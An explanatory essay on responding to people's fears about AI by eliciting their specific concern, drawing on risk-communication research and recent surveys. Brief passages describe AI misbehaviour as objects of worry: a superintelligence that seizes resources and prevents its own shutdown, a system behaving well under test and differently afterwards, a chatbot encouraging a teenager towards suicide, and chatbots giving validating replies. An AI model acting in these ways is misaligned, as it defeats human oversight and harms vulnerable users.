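# Responding to worries about the future of AI by finding the specific concern and correcting misunderstandings

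## The advice and the ideas it depends on

Finding the specific concern is a way of talking with someone who is afraid of artificial intelligence (AI). The person who knows more about the technology starts by asking what the other person fears and how they think it would happen, rather than by assuring them that things will probably be all right. They then check whether the fear rests on a false belief or on a word the two of them understand differently. Finally, they answer the worry they heard, which may not be the one they expected.

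The advice to find out what worries people was given about other risks before it was given about AI. Doctors have long had to decide what to tell a frightened patient, and public agencies face the same decision with people who live near a hazard. Covello's *The EPA's Seven Cardinal Rules of Risk Communication*, adapted from rules that the US Environmental Protection Agency issued in 1988, tells officials to find out what people know and think about a risk instead of assuming. People who want to raise concern about AI give each other the same advice. "Listen first" is one of six recommendations in *How to discuss AI Risks*, a guide from the Center for AI Safety, a US non-profit that wants the public to take catastrophic risks from AI seriously. In *AI Anxiety and What You Can Do About It* (2026), a post on a personal blog, a manager describes asking team members who bring up AI in one-to-one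 meetings what specifically worries them.

Asking people what specifically worries them identifies the concern to answer, but is not in itself a way to calm them. A doctor who asks usually hopes to calm the patient, while the Center for AI Safety hopes citizens will become more concerned.

### One sentence from three people

Suppose that a translator, a parent and a student each say, "I am scared of what AI will do."

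Knowing that someone is a translator is not enough to tell a listener what worries her about AI. *What's scaring people about AI?*, by Travis M., separates sixteen worries that people may have in mind when they call themselves concerned about AI. One is job loss, defined as the large-scale replacement of human labour by automated systems, and a person with this worry may be describing something that has already begun. The Cambrian News interviewed a 46-year-old translator in Wales whose last translation job had come three months earlier and who was looking to retrain. She expected the profession to turn mostly into proofreading machine output. She also had a worry unrelated to her own income. She had often worked in Indonesian for charities that deal with modern slavery, and she feared the misunderstandings that a machine interpreter could cause in those conversations.

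The parent is thinking of the chatbot on his son's phone. He may fear that his son will become attached to it, and Travis M. lists bonds with AI companions as a risk that could lead to emotional manipulation or unhealthy dependence. Or the parent may have heard of something worse, such as the real incident the Center for AI Safety cites in which ChatGPT encouraged a teenager towards suicide. Limiting the son's hours of use might settle a fear about attachment, but it would do little for a fear about what the chatbot could encourage him to do.

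The student expects humanity to die out, and understanding that fear requires two terms. In this debate, advanced AI means systems that can do most or all intellectual work better than people can. Existential risk from AI is the possibility that such systems will cause human extinction or a permanent and severe loss of human control over the future. The Center for AI Safety explains the idea without using either term. It says that many experts believe people will soon build AIs far smarter and more powerful than themselves, and that there is a good chance nobody will be able to control what those AIs do.

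Travis M. describes one way this could end badly. Somebody gives a superintelligence, an AI far beyond people in every field, the goal of making as much money as possible. More resources serve that goal, so the system has reason to take all of them. It also has reason to stop anyone from switching it off, because it would then make no more money. Experts disagree sharply about how likely this is. In September 2026, the news reported a warning from Jacob Coxon, who had worked at the AI companies OpenAI and Anthropic and had just resigned from Anthropic, that humanity was on course for extinction soon. Hamiel (2026), in *Human Extinction and the AI Psychosis Factory*, called the claim "absolutely preposterous". The student may have read both. Or the student may be thinking of a slower change, which Travis M. counts as a separate worry, in which nobody dies but people hand over one decision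 after another to AI until they have few left to make.

The reply "The companies test their models" does not address all three worries. Testing matters, and the Center for AI Safety offers government evaluation of major models as a reason for hope, but it doesn't help the translator. If anything, a well-tested model will do her work more reliably. Tests of whether a model can help an attacker or will resist a shutdown begin to answer the student, and tests of how a chatbot replies to an unhappy fourteen-year-old begin to answer the parent. A speaker who has only one kind of test in mind therefore answers at most one of the three, and possibly none, because the student may fear that a capable system would behave well under test and differently afterwards.

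### Reassurance, questions and misunderstandings

Blanket reassurance is a general statement that there is no need to worry, made without finding out what the person fears. Even a reply that sounds like a reason, such as "The companies test their models," works as blanket reassurance if the speaker has not asked about the fear. Specific reassurance gives reasons why one particular feared outcome is unlikely or manageable.

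Medicine makes nearly the same distinction. *Developing and testing a measure of consultation-based reassurance* (Holt and Pincus, 2016) presents a questionnaire on which patients with low back pain rate what their doctor did. For "generic reassurance", patients rate how far the doctor told them that they should not be worried, that everything would be fine, or that the doctor had no serious concerns about their back. A doctor could say the first two to any patient. The items for "cognitive reassurance", the clinical name for the specific kind, cover whether the doctor explained how the treatment would help, made sure that the patient understood the plan, and checked that they had understood the explanation of their symptoms.

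The cognitive items match the advice about AI closely but not completely. A doctor could score well on all three without addressing what was worrying the patient. The longer list from which Holt and Pincus chose their items included explaining the symptoms in relation to the patient's concerns, but the final version left that item out. It does have a separate group of items about the earlier part of the visit, which cover encouraging patients to voice their concerns, listening attentively and summarising what they said. The advice about AI combines the two groups and makes the explanation depend on the listening. The evidence behind the reassurance also differs, because a doctor who reports no serious concerns has usually examined the patient's back, while an AI expert who predicts that everything will be fine has examined nothing comparable.

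Blanket statements about AI can alarm people as easily as they soothe them. In *Translation in the Age of AI*, Manning (2026) recalls that when family, friends and colleagues hear she is studying for a master's degree in translation, they tell her that AI is "definitely taking over your job" or that surely nobody will need human translators in a few years. They have asked no more about her concerns than someone who tells her not to worry.

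Eliciting means asking open questions until the person has said what they fear, how they think it would happen and why they believe it. It is easy to stop too soon. The Center for AI Safety tells its readers to listen first, but it also suggests what they will hear. It says that worries about unemployment are often worries about losing meaningful control over one's life, and that worries about bias may come down to a concern that AIs will not learn what people want them to learn. That may be true of some people, but the Welsh translator was talking about work and pay, and a listener who assumed a deeper meaning would have misunderstood her. A summary at the end ("so it is the rates, more than the machines?") gives the speaker a chance to correct the listener.

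The specific concern may rest on a misconception, a factual belief that the available evidence shows to be false. For example, a parent might believe that a company employee types the chatbot's replies, and fear that this stranger is grooming his son. Explaining how chatbots generate text removes that fear. It may also give him a new one, because he now knows that his son can have a harmful conversation with no human on the other end to notice.

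The trouble may instead be a miscommunication, in which the two people understand the same words or numbers differently without either necessarily believing anything false. For example, a researcher may say "tested" to mean checked for dangerous abilities, such as skill at breaking into computer networks, while the parent hears a promise that the product is suitable for children. More evidence about the tests will not help until one of them explains what "tested" covers.

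Some worries don't come from a false belief or a missing fact. The Welsh translator, for example, had no false belief to correct. A listener who expects a missing fact behind every fear is relying on what scholars call the deficit model, the assumption that people worry because they lack knowledge and will stop once they have it.

### Four aims that can pull apart

Whether a reply succeeds depends on its purpose, which people who discuss reassurance often leave unstated. *Communicating uncertainty about facts, numbers and science* (van der Bles, van der Linden and colleagues, 2019) sorts the possible effects of a message into effects on cognition, emotion, trust, and behaviour and decision-making. After a conversation about AI, the worried person may likewise hold more accurate beliefs, feel less distress, trust the speaker more, or be better able to decide or act.

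With luck, one answer does all of this, but many answers do not. The student may ask in the hope of hearing that nobody serious expects extinction, and an honest expert has to reply that some of the people who have built these systems do. The student's beliefs then become more accurate, but the student is more distressed. The reverse can happen with the translator. Kindly telling her that the human touch is irreplaceable might give her a better evening but lead her to lose six months in which she could have retrained.

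Even asking about a concern can cause worry. According to *How are emotional distress and reassurance expressed in medical consultations*, open questions help patients explore their concerns and build rapport with the clinician, but can also act as a warning that something unpleasant is coming. If an expert gravely asks a parent to say exactly what he is afraid of, the parent may conclude that there is something to be afraid of.

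It is less clear whether trust should be one of the aims. Van der Bles and colleagues write that many scientists and policymakers suspect that admitting uncertainty makes them look incompetent, while the philosopher Onora O'Neill has proposed that doing so might build trust. Either way, trust is worth having only if the speaker deserves it. Covello advises officials to state their credentials but not to ask for or expect the public's trust.

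Professions also rank the aims differently. Holt and Pincus define reassurance as any behaviour by a physician that could reduce worry in a concerned patient. This was reasonable for the patients they studied. They had excluded people with warning signs of serious disease, and the remaining kind of back pain usually has a good outlook, so physicians could usually calm patients by telling them the truth. Under Covello's first rule, by contrast, the goal is to inform the public and involve them in decisions, rather than to defuse their concern. The ITRC, a coalition of US state environmental regulators, likewise describes risk communication as education that lets people make decisions. Covello does allow reassurance as one of several possible objectives, provided the communicator chooses it beforehand.

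Worries about AI seem more like the problem regulators face than the one a back-pain clinic faces, because nobody has screened out the serious cases and experts disagree about some of the worries. Accuracy and the ability to decide therefore matter more than reducing distress, and a fall in distress counts as a success when a true answer caused it. Distress still matters, because a student too frightened to sleep will not weigh evidence well.

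### Who speaks, and to how many

The people who answer worries about AI include researchers, company staff, government officials, journalists and clinicians, who differ in their training, knowledge and ability to act. Coleman (2026), in *AI anxiety has entered the therapy chat*, cites Candice Thompson, a Silicon Valley therapist who now regularly hears fears about AI, including from clients outside the technology industry. A therapist is trained to draw out a fear but may know no more than the client about whether it is realistic. Many researchers can better judge whether a fear is realistic but lack training in drawing it out. Companies know their own systems best but also sell them, so a listener has reason to discount their reassurance. Officials, unlike journalists, can promise action.

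The person who assesses a risk is often not the person who describes it to the public, and information gets lost between them. Van der Bles and colleagues give the example of the British government's 2002 dossier on Iraqi weapons, whose public version did not convey clearly enough the intelligence analysts' warnings about the limits of their evidence.

The size of the audience changes the task more than the speaker's profession does. In a private conversation, the expert can ask follow-up questions and notice when an explanation has missed. A broadcast, meaning any single message to many people, allows neither. *AI has sparked anxiety* (Hale and Raney, 2026), a report for the US radio network NPR, described how earlier generations managed such fears. The translator, the parent and the student could all have been listening, but none of them could have replied. Advice on handling the feeling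 has at least some use for all three, which may be why broadcasters choose it. A detailed answer to the student's fear would also reach the parent, who may never have thought about extinction.

A broadcaster can still ask about people's concerns and beliefs, but only beforehand and from a sample. Covello recommends using interviews, discussion groups, advisory groups, surveys and free telephone lines, then writing messages for particular subgroups and pretesting them. This can uncover common misconceptions, but it can't show whether a particular listener holds one of them or understood "tested" as the speaker meant it.

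Chatbots do not clearly belong on either side. In principle, a chatbot could put the first question to each of millions of people and follow up on every answer, which no expert has time to do. *Your Chatbot Isn’t a Therapist* (New York Times, 2026), written by clinicians, describes patients who take chatbots the fears they would once have taken to family or friends, and who get "warm, confident and validating" replies. Warmth may ease distress, but validation is a poor way to find a misconception, because a reply that affirms whatever the user typed can affirm the student's certainty of doom as readily as a neighbour's certainty that AI is all hype. When the fear is about AI, the user is also being comforted by a product of the industry they fear.

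## Theories of risk perception and risk communication

### The deficit model and the Cumbrian farmers

The deficit model holds that people worry only because they lack facts. If that is right, an expert has no reason to ask what they fear. Much early research on public attitudes to science rested on this model. *Science knowledge and attitudes across cultures* (Allum, Sturgis and colleagues, 2008) describes how it took hold. Scientists and governments saw the public growing more suspicious of science and feared for research budgets. Surveys in the 1980s then found that Europeans and Americans knew little textbook science, and some people took this to explain the suspicion. On this view, the public resisted nuclear energy or genetic science out of ignorance, superstition and fear.

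A much-cited case against the model is that of sheep farmers in Cumbria, in north-west England, which Wynne's *Misunderstood misunderstanding* (1992) reconstructs from long interviews. After the Chernobyl nuclear accident of 1986, thunderstorms washed radioactive caesium on to the Cumbrian hills. Scientists and politicians at first dismissed the effects as negligible. On 20 June, the government banned the movement and slaughter of sheep in the affected areas, and scientists assured farmers that the ban would last about three weeks. Farmers could bear that, because few hill lambs are ready for sale before late August. After three weeks, the government extended the ban indefinitely. About 150 Cumbrian farms were still under it when Wynne wrote.

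The three-week promise was a specific reassurance based on scientific reasoning that turned out to be wrong. The scientists had based their model on alkaline clay, which binds caesium so that plants can't absorb it. The hills have acid, peaty soil, in which caesium stays mobile, so plants kept absorbing it and lambs kept eating it. Scientists kept advising farmers to hold their lambs back from sale because levels would soon fall. Some farmers who followed this advice lost their compensation because they had not sold within the set period.

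Asking the farmers would have prevented some mistakes, though not the error about soil chemistry, which they had no way of knowing about. Officials suggested keeping lambs longer on the cleaner valley pastures, but hill farms have very little valley grass, and one farmer said the lambs would have turned it into a desert within days. Researchers fenced sheep into plots to test whether a mineral spread on the ground would bind the caesium. The farmers warned that hill sheep lose condition in enclosures, which would ruin the experiment. The researchers ignored them, and later quietly abandoned the trial for the reason the farmers had given.

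Many farmers also suspected that the caesium came from the nearby Sellafield nuclear complex. Scientists replied that the isotope ratio in the samples matched Chernobyl. Fresh Chernobyl fallout contains about twice as much caesium-137 as caesium-134, while the older material from Sellafield contains about ten times as much. When the interviewers asked sceptical farmers to explain their doubts, many began talking about a fire at the Sellafield site in 1957 and the secrecy that followed. Wynne admits that the interviewers did not at first recognise this as an answer. The farmers were explaining why they did not believe the people making the claim, and a better explanation of isotopes would not have addressed that. They were also partly right about the source, because officials later conceded that only about half the caesium came from Chernobyl and that the rest included fallout from weapons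 tests and the 1957 fire.

Wynne concludes that people judge a scientific claim partly by the record and conduct of whoever makes it. He thinks this is reasonable, and argues that trust itself also depends on people's social ties. Many of the farmers had relatives or neighbours who worked at Sellafield, and they would not voice their doubts to journalists. He says an attitude survey might easily have recorded them as "don't knows". People asked about a fear in front of their colleagues, or the company they depend on, may likewise give a polite answer rather than a true one.

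The case is limited as evidence because it is a single episode, and an unusually bad one for the experts, who were wrong about the main fact. Its lesson is also open to dispute. *Woolly thinking in the field*, a critical Times Higher Education review of a book that includes the study, called the book's results "hardly surprising" and said they showed that local people had great difficulty understanding science and distrusted experts. That is close to the interpretation Wynne set out to overturn.

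### How much knowledge matters

Allum and colleagues pooled 193 nationally representative surveys from 40 countries. Most of the surveys tested knowledge of science with true-or-false questions, such as whether lasers work by focusing sound waves. Among people of similar age, sex and education, those who scored one standard deviation above average, higher than about five people in six, were on average 0.08 standard deviations more favourable to science. Differences in knowledge account for less than one per cent of the differences in attitude.

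The link between knowledge and attitudes varies by topic, which matters more than the average for anyone answering a particular fear. The coefficient between general scientific knowledge and attitudes to science in general was 0.14. For general knowledge and attitudes to genetically modified food it was close to zero, and for attitudes to environmental science it was slightly negative. But when the quiz asked specifically about genes, knowledge had a small positive link with attitudes to modified food, about 0.07 if one adds up the terms of the model.

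The deficit model is partly right. Knowledge of science and approval of it are weakly correlated almost everywhere. In *Testing the cultural-invariance hypothesis*, Sturgis, Brunton-Smith and colleagues (2024) found a positive correlation in all but one of 144 countries. Allum and colleagues allow that there is "at least a grain of truth" in the saying "to know science is to love it". People also hold false beliefs that change what they do, as the work on radon below shows. But it doesn't follow that a person who is worried needs a science lesson.

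None of this research measures fear of AI, and a correlation can't show that teaching people would change their minds. It is also uncertain whether knowing more makes people's views more positive or more negative. Allum and colleagues cite a British study in which well-informed people held both the most positive and the most negative views of agricultural biotechnology. Similarly, a student who fears extinction from AI may have read more about AI than the person trying to reassure him.

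### Dread, the unknown and outrage

Two people can agree on every figure and still disagree about how risky something is. Suppose one technology kills 1,000 people every year, and another has a one-in-a-million chance each year of killing a billion. Both have an expected toll of 1,000 deaths a year, so they are equally risky if ranked by expected loss, but the second is far worse if ranked by the worst possible outcome. Bostrom's *Risk Perceptions* (1997) lists both rankings among the formal definitions that experts use, so experts can disagree in this way too. In conversation, each side can easily conclude, mistakenly, that the other has the numbers wrong.

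In his research review *Perception of risk* (1987), the psychologist Paul Slovic found that two dimensions explain lay judgements of a technology's risk better than its expected deaths do. One is dread, which is high when a hazard seems catastrophic, uncontrollable and irreversible. The other is the unknown, which is high when a hazard is new, invisible and poorly understood by science. Bostrom reports that people can rank hazards roughly correctly by annual deaths, but that their ratings of risk also reflect catastrophic potential and controllability. She also cites a study in which the probability of death was a primary influence on intuitive judgements, so the two dimensions add to the death toll's influence rather than replace it.

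In *Public Perception of AI is a Signal* (2026), communication consultant Warwick applies the scheme to AI. She expects AI to score high on both dimensions because people dread what it may do to work and human survival, and because much of the harm they fear has not yet happened. She points out that nuclear hazards were at least physically definable.

AI, however, covers too many different hazards to have one place on Slovic's map. Extinction belongs at the extreme of both dimensions, dread and the unknown, because it would be catastrophic and irreversible and nobody has seen it happen. The translator's loss of work is familiar and visible, but it frightens her because she can't control it. The parent could control the phone, but he can't see what the chatbot writes. Pointing out that cars kill more people than chatbots do addresses none of these fears. Under Slovic's scheme, the parent would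 probably gain more from learning what he can see and switch off, and the student from learning who could intervene and how. A speaker still has to ask which fear someone has, because the two dimensions describe how groups of people rate hazards.

Dread is not in itself a mistake. In *Risk Perception and Communication Unplugged* (1995), the psychologist Baruch Fischhoff, who worked with Slovic on the early studies, treats the possible size of a catastrophe as a question for scientists and the extra weight to give catastrophes as a question of public policy. An expert who tells the student that he worries too much about unlikely disasters is giving an opinion about values.

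Peter Sandman, a risk communication consultant, expressed a similar idea in the formula "risk = hazard + outrage". Hazard is the probability and size of the harm, as a technical analyst would measure them. Outrage covers the rest of people's response, including whether they chose the risk, whether they can control it and whether those responsible have treated them fairly. Indoor radon, a radioactive gas that seeps into houses from the ground and can cause lung cancer, is a serious hazard that causes relatively little outrage. Bostrom notes that experts in a 1987 study by the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) ranked it at the top of 31 environmental problems, along with workers' exposure to chemicals. Opinion polls from about the same time put it much lower, with chemical waste and water pollution first. People can usually blame a company for chemical waste, but not for radon, which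 occurs naturally.

Sandman advises communicators facing an outraged audience to address the outrage as well as explain the hazard. He also warns against over-reassurance. An official who promises more safety than the evidence supports loses credibility if things go badly. The promise can alarm people even before then, because listeners who feel torn tend to take up whichever side the official neglects. In Cumbria, officials lost credibility when their three-week promise failed. By the same reasoning, a researcher who tells the student that extinction is science fiction invites him to list the scientists who disagree.

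The formula is a practitioner's rule of thumb. Hazard is measured in deaths or probabilities and outrage has no unit, so the two can't literally be added, and the sum describes perceived risk more than risk itself. The formula can also mislead a speaker who labels anger as outrage and then ignores what the angry person is saying. The Cumbrian farmers were outraged, but they were also right about the grass. A translator may be angry that companies trained their systems on other translators' work without asking. Her complaint is about fairness, so an estimate of her chances of finding work won't answer it.

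### Fischhoff's stages and the EPA's rules

Fischhoff's essay is mainly a history of what risk communicators tried before they learned to ask people what they thought. He divides it into stages, each beginning with the hope that "all we have to do" is one more thing. The AI examples in the table are invented. The last column gives Fischhoff's reasons why each stage falls short.

| "All we have to do is ..." | An AI company at this stage | Why it falls short |
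|---|---|---|
| get the numbers right | tests its model carefully and says nothing | if the risk becomes an issue, the earlier silence looks suspicious |
| tell them the numbers | publishes the scores as its engineers wrote them | few people can read them, and the company looks out of touch |
| explain what we mean by the numbers | says what each test covers | it explains too much, when people may only want to know how the thing works |
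| show them that they've accepted similar risks in the past | points out that people already fly on autopilot | people accept risks for their benefits, so one risk does not justify another |
| show them that it's a good deal for them | lists the hours its product saves | the choice of presentation can look manipulative, and the deal may be a bad one |
| treat them nice | trains its staff to answer warmly | a smooth manner can look like a substitute for substance |
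| make them partners | lets parents and workers help decide what to test | people may learn of problems they had never imagined |

The eighth and final stage is "all of the above", because later stages build on earlier ones without replacing them. A warm, well-run consultation about a model is no use if the model was badly tested. Fischhoff calls his account speculative because nobody had documented the field's history systematically, but he had watched much of it himself. He is most critical of the fourth stage. In a 1988 manual for managers of chemical plants, Sandman, Covello and Slovic included a table for comparing risks and repeatedly warned, in capital letters, that using it that way could severely damage the reader's credibility.

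Blanket reassurance fits best at the sixth stage, because it is kind but gives no information. Asking questions starts to matter at the third stage, because a speaker can't choose which numbers to explain without knowing what people need to decide. Fischhoff gives the example of an artery operation with many possible side effects. Modelling the patient's decision showed that only a few would make a practical difference to it, so a doctor should hide nothing but make sure the patient understands those few.

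By the seventh stage, asking has a second purpose. Fischhoff writes that just asking "redefines a relationship", because it treats the other person as someone who may know something. Asking early does more good, because the answers can still affect what the experts study. He doesn't expect it to make everyone content. He thinks communication should not hide cases in which people are getting a bad deal, and the best he hopes for is "fewer, but better conflicts". The translator, for example, might argue about pay and retraining instead of whether machines can translate.

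The EPA had already put partnership first on its list in 1988. The seven rules that Covello and Frederick Allen wrote for the agency tell officials to:

1. accept and involve the public as a legitimate partner;
2. plan carefully and evaluate their efforts;
3. listen to the public's specific concerns;
4. be honest, frank and open;
5. coordinate and collaborate with other credible sources;
6. meet the needs of the media;
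7. speak clearly and with compassion.

The list offers no method for finding out what the specific concerns in the third rule are.

### The mental models method

At Carnegie Mellon University, Fischhoff, Granger Morgan, Ann Bostrom and Cynthia Atman developed a method based on mental models. A mental model is a person's own picture of how a hazard arises and what could prevent it. The method compares that picture with the experts' and aims a message at the differences that matter. Their book *Risk Communication* explains the method, using radon as the running example.

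The first step is to draw the experts' understanding of the risk as an influence diagram, in which arrows connect labelled factors. An arrow from one factor to another means that knowing the first should change your prediction of the second. A simple diagram for radon would run from the gas in the soil, through cracks in the foundations and the ventilation of the house, to the amount people breathe in and their chance of lung cancer. It would also include what a householder can do, such as testing the house or paying someone to seal and ventilate it. In *Mental Models for Scientists Communicating With the Public*, a 2023 essay in Issues in Science and Technology, Kara Morgan and Fischhoff add that the researchers should first ask some of the intended audience about their goals and options, so that the diagram covers the decision people face.

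In the next step, open interviews, the interviewer invites people to talk about the hazard in their own words and uses the diagram to keep track of what they have covered. Kara Morgan and Fischhoff say that these interviews almost always turn up surprises. In the radon interviews, people assumed that the gas contaminated a house permanently, like the chemicals at a toxic waste site. In fact radon decays within days, and a householder can fix the problem fairly easily by keeping more from getting in. People who think a bad result would mean a ruined house have a reason never to test. A leaflet that only said how many people radon kills would not have corrected this mistake, and might have frightened them and made them even less willing to test.

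Experts' understanding of a risk can also be incomplete. In Kenya, food safety specialists could not understand why a disinfectant dip for chicken carcasses was unpopular. Consumers were afraid of the disinfectant. In such cases, the researchers add the missing factor to the expert diagram and, if necessary, bring in someone who knows about it.

Interviews are slow, so researchers can hold only a few, and a belief that three interviewees share may be rare or almost universal in the population. The third step is therefore to give a larger sample a questionnaire, with closed questions that take their wording from the interviews. Someone addressing a large audience needs this step, but someone in a private conversation only needs to learn what the other person believes.

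The fourth step, drafting the message, mostly involves deciding what to leave out. In *Development and Evaluation of Communications*, Morgan, Fischhoff and colleagues observe that the interviews and questionnaires usually uncover many more gaps and misconceptions than a short message can address. They advise choosing the facts that would change what people judge or do. For example, a message about radon should say that radon problems can be fixed, but it can omit the gas's place in the periodic table.

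Finally, the researchers test the draft on readers and revise it. In *Evaluating Risk Communications*, Bostrom, Atman and colleagues (1994) compared three radon brochures in three ways. They asked readers to think aloud as they read, which reveals passages that people misunderstand. They gave readers problems to solve, which shows whether they can use what they have learned. They also gave a true-or-false test on which readers could say how sure they were, which separates confident mistakes from guesses.

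Which brochure works best depends on how its effects are measured. When other researchers tested several radon brochures on homeowners, one with a coaxing tone that described the risk in words raised quiz scores the most. Two that gave figures did better at aligning homeowners' perceived risk with their actual risk. The EPA's brochure and one with a commanding tone left homeowners wanting less additional information. A communicator might consider that last result a success if the goal was to calm people, but not if it was to inform them.

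Accurate knowledge may not change behaviour much. *Promoting Remedial Response to the Risk of Radon* (1989) covers New Jersey residents whose homes had tested above four picocuries per litre, the level at which the EPA recommends action. They were well informed, but their feelings and plans had little to do with the amount of radon in their homes, and excessive optimism was more common than overreaction. The mental models method can find and correct a false belief, but the person may still worry too much or too little.

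### One AI risk, drawn twice

The method used for gas in basements could also be applied to the student's fear that people will lose control of an advanced AI for good. An expert diagram might start with what developers train the system to do and what it has learned to pursue, which may differ. Other points would represent how capable the system is, what money and computers it can access, whether tests reveal how it behaves outside the test, and whether anyone monitoring it could switch it off in time. Arrows would run from competition between companies to several of these points, since a company in a hurry may test for less time and hesitate longer before shutting a product down.

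An interviewer might then ask the student how he thinks it would happen. He might say that an AI will wake up, come to hate the people who use it and seize the weapons, and that the companies could pull the plug but won't, because they make too much money. His last point is in the expert diagram, under competition. The diagram doesn't include waking up or hatred, because a system like Travis M.'s money-making superintelligence would need neither. The student leaves out the gap between what developers intend and what a system learns, and he assumes there is a single plug, when a capable system might be running on many machines.

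Correcting the part about hatred may only replace one fear with another. The student may also ask who would have the authority to switch the system off. If the experts left that out of their diagram, they should add it.

The first step, drawing the experts' diagram, is the harder problem for AI. Scientists agreed well enough about radon to draw one diagram. AI experts disagree about how strong some of the arrows are and whether some exist at all, such as the one from greater capability to less control. A belief that contradicts one expert's diagram may therefore fit another's. The communicator can mark the disputed arrows or show two diagrams. Either way, he can call the student's belief a misconception only if it conflicts with something on which the experts' diagrams agree and for which they have evidence.

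## Surveys and interviews on what worries people about AI

In June 2026, 52% of US adults were more concerned than excited about the growing use of AI in daily life, according to McClain and Park's *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* (Pew Research Center, 2026). Another 37% were equally concerned and excited, and 9% were more excited than concerned.

The overall figure was also 52% in 2023, but over those three years concern rose from 42% to 55% among adults under 30 and fell from 59% to 47% among people aged 50 to 64. The figure combines different worries too, since the translator, the parent and the student would all have given the same answer.

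### The polls of September and October 2026

By the autumn, pollsters were asking about the pace of AI and about human survival. In a poll by the Associated Press and the research centre NORC, 64% of adults said AI is developing too fast. Fortune's *64% of Americans think AI is moving too fast* (2026) reports that about eight in ten thought it very or extremely important for the government to keep AI under human control, and about as many said the same about protecting workers.

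Many people worry both that AI will take jobs and that it will get out of control. Ron Theusch, a 58-year-old truck driver in Minnesota, told the reporters that his main concern was job loss, including his own. He could picture self-driving trucks running day and night. He then brought up *Terminator* and said he could do nothing to control where AI ends up. Explaining why the film is unrealistic would not have addressed his main concern.

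In September, while people inside AI companies were publicly warning about their own products, Politico polled more than 2,000 adults about the chance that advanced AI could destroy humanity. Landymore (2026), in *The Majority of Americans Are Now Terrified of AI*, reports that about two thirds thought the chance was at least "moderate", 17% were "almost certain", and 48% wanted to pause development. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?*, from the same month, reports that most Americans worry that AI models will act on their own to harm people, but want to slow development rather than stop it. The two polls don't necessarily conflict, because someone who wants AI to slow down may choose a pause when the alternative is to carry on building.

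Marketplace's *AI is high on the list of what Americans fear most* (2026) reports on Chapman University's yearly survey, which ranks AI-related fears among Americans' other fears. Fear of AI harming the political process came third, after corrupt officials and another world war, and fear of AI hurting the economy came seventh. Fear of AI replacing people at work was lower but still in the top 25. Chapman published the results in October but collected the answers in the spring, so September's warnings did not influence them.

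### How the wording changes the answers

Roser (2026), in *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive*, compared five US surveys and found that negative views outnumbered positive ones in every case. The margin depended a good deal on the answers people could choose from, and the share favourable to AI ranged from about a tenth to a third. In Pew's survey, which let people say they were equally concerned and excited, only 9% were mainly excited. Quinnipiac University asked whether AI would do more harm or more good, and 55% said more harm while 34% said more good. The Annenberg Public Policy Center, which also offered a middle answer, found in early 2026 that 42% were negative, 17% were positive and 32% were in between.

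Offering a "not sure" option can also affect a poll's results. Pew Research Center's *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly* reports that in February 2026, 63% said too quickly, 19% said about the right pace, 2% said too slowly, and 16% were not sure. In the Associated Press poll, 27% said the pace was about right and 8% said too slow, which leaves almost nobody unsure. Some of the Associated Press respondents might have said they had no opinion if they had been given that option, although the two polls were several months apart.

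Questions about extinction are especially sensitive to wording. In September, Quinnipiac asked, "How concerned are you that future AI systems could potentially threaten human survival?" 38% were very concerned and 35% somewhat concerned. Roser adds these together and concludes that 73% believe there is a risk. That is fair, but because the question says "could potentially", the 73% can include both a person who thinks the chance is one in a thousand and answers "somewhat", and the student, who expects extinction.

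All five surveys in Roser's comparison used random samples. He left out opt-in panels, which anyone can join, because they can be badly wrong. In one such poll, 20% of Americans under 30 agreed that the Holocaust is a myth, but when Pew asked a random sample, 3% did. Several of the more detailed studies of AI worries recruited people online without random sampling, so their comparisons between worries are more useful than their exact percentages.

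### Which worry comes first

*What concerns people about AI?*, by Travis M., gives the full results of the study behind the list of sixteen worries. In October 2025, 403 Americans rated each worry from 0 ("not at all concerned") to 4 ("extremely concerned"). Misinformation ranked first, scams and manipulation second, authoritarian control third, and job loss fourth. The student's fear of superintelligence ranked thirteenth, and bonds with AI companions, which may be what the parent fears, ranked fifteenth. The order in the middle of the list is uncertain because many of the averages are close together. Every worry averaged above 2 ("somewhat concerned") except the worry that AI systems might suffer.

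A survey with a different list of harms produced a different ranking. In November and December 2025, the polling company YouGov surveyed 51,993 Americans for Anthropic, the company that makes the chatbot Claude. Anthropic (2026) reports that, of 20 possible harms, job loss worried the most people (64%), followed by cognitive dependency, or people losing the ability to think for themselves (56%), and misinformation (52%). Travis M.'s study left cognitive dependency off its list, so it could not appear in that ranking. The study also left out the environmental impact of data centres, an omission that Travis M. acknowledges.

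An open question avoids this problem. For *How Americans View AI and Its Impact on People and Society*, Pew Research Center (2025) surveyed 5,023 adults in June 2025 and asked the 57% who rated AI's risks to society as high to explain their main reason in their own words. Of these, 27% said that AI erodes human abilities and connections, 18% mentioned the difficulty of telling what is true, 17% doubts about people's ability to control AI, and 11% crime and other malicious uses. People can expect a harm without it being their main reason for worry. Job loss is not among these four leading reasons, although 71% of Americans told Pew a year later that they expect AI to reduce the number of jobs.

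The largest set of open answers comes from interviews in December 2025, when Anthropic invited everyone with a Claude account to talk to a version of Claude about their hopes and fears. Within a week, 80,508 people in 159 countries did so. Anthropic's *What 81,000 people want from AI* explains that the chatbot asked a set list of questions and adapted its follow-ups to the answers. Claude then sorted the worries into categories. Unreliability was the most common worry, at 27%, and 11% of people had no concerns.

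| Who asked | How they asked | Most common worries | Loss of control or extinction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Travis M. | rate each of 16 worries | misinformation, scams, authoritarian control | superintelligence was 13th |
| Anthropic, with YouGov | rate each of 20 harms | job loss, cognitive dependency, misinformation | AI "going rogue" was less common than crime, surveillance or terrorism |
| Pew Research Center | give the main reason for rating risks high | lost abilities and connections, false information, control of AI | 17% mentioned control |
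| Anthropic, with its chatbot | talk about hopes, then fears | unreliability, jobs, loss of autonomy | 6.7% mentioned existential risk |

The last column shows how much asking about extinction directly can raise the share of people who express concern about it. When Quinnipiac named the threat, 73% of Americans said they were at least somewhat concerned, but only 6.7% of the people Claude interviewed brought up existential risk. Part of the difference is due to the sample, since the interviewees used an AI product and two thirds of them felt positive about AI overall. Still, an expert who starts by asking about extinction will hear far more about it than one who asks what worries the person.

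The chatbot's question was also leading, because it asked what people hoped for and then whether AI could develop in ways that would go against that hope. Someone who has just wished for help with paperwork will naturally think of a tool that gets the paperwork wrong. Interviewees were also talking to the company's product about the company's industry, so some may have been polite, as Wynne's sheep farmers might have been in an attitude survey.

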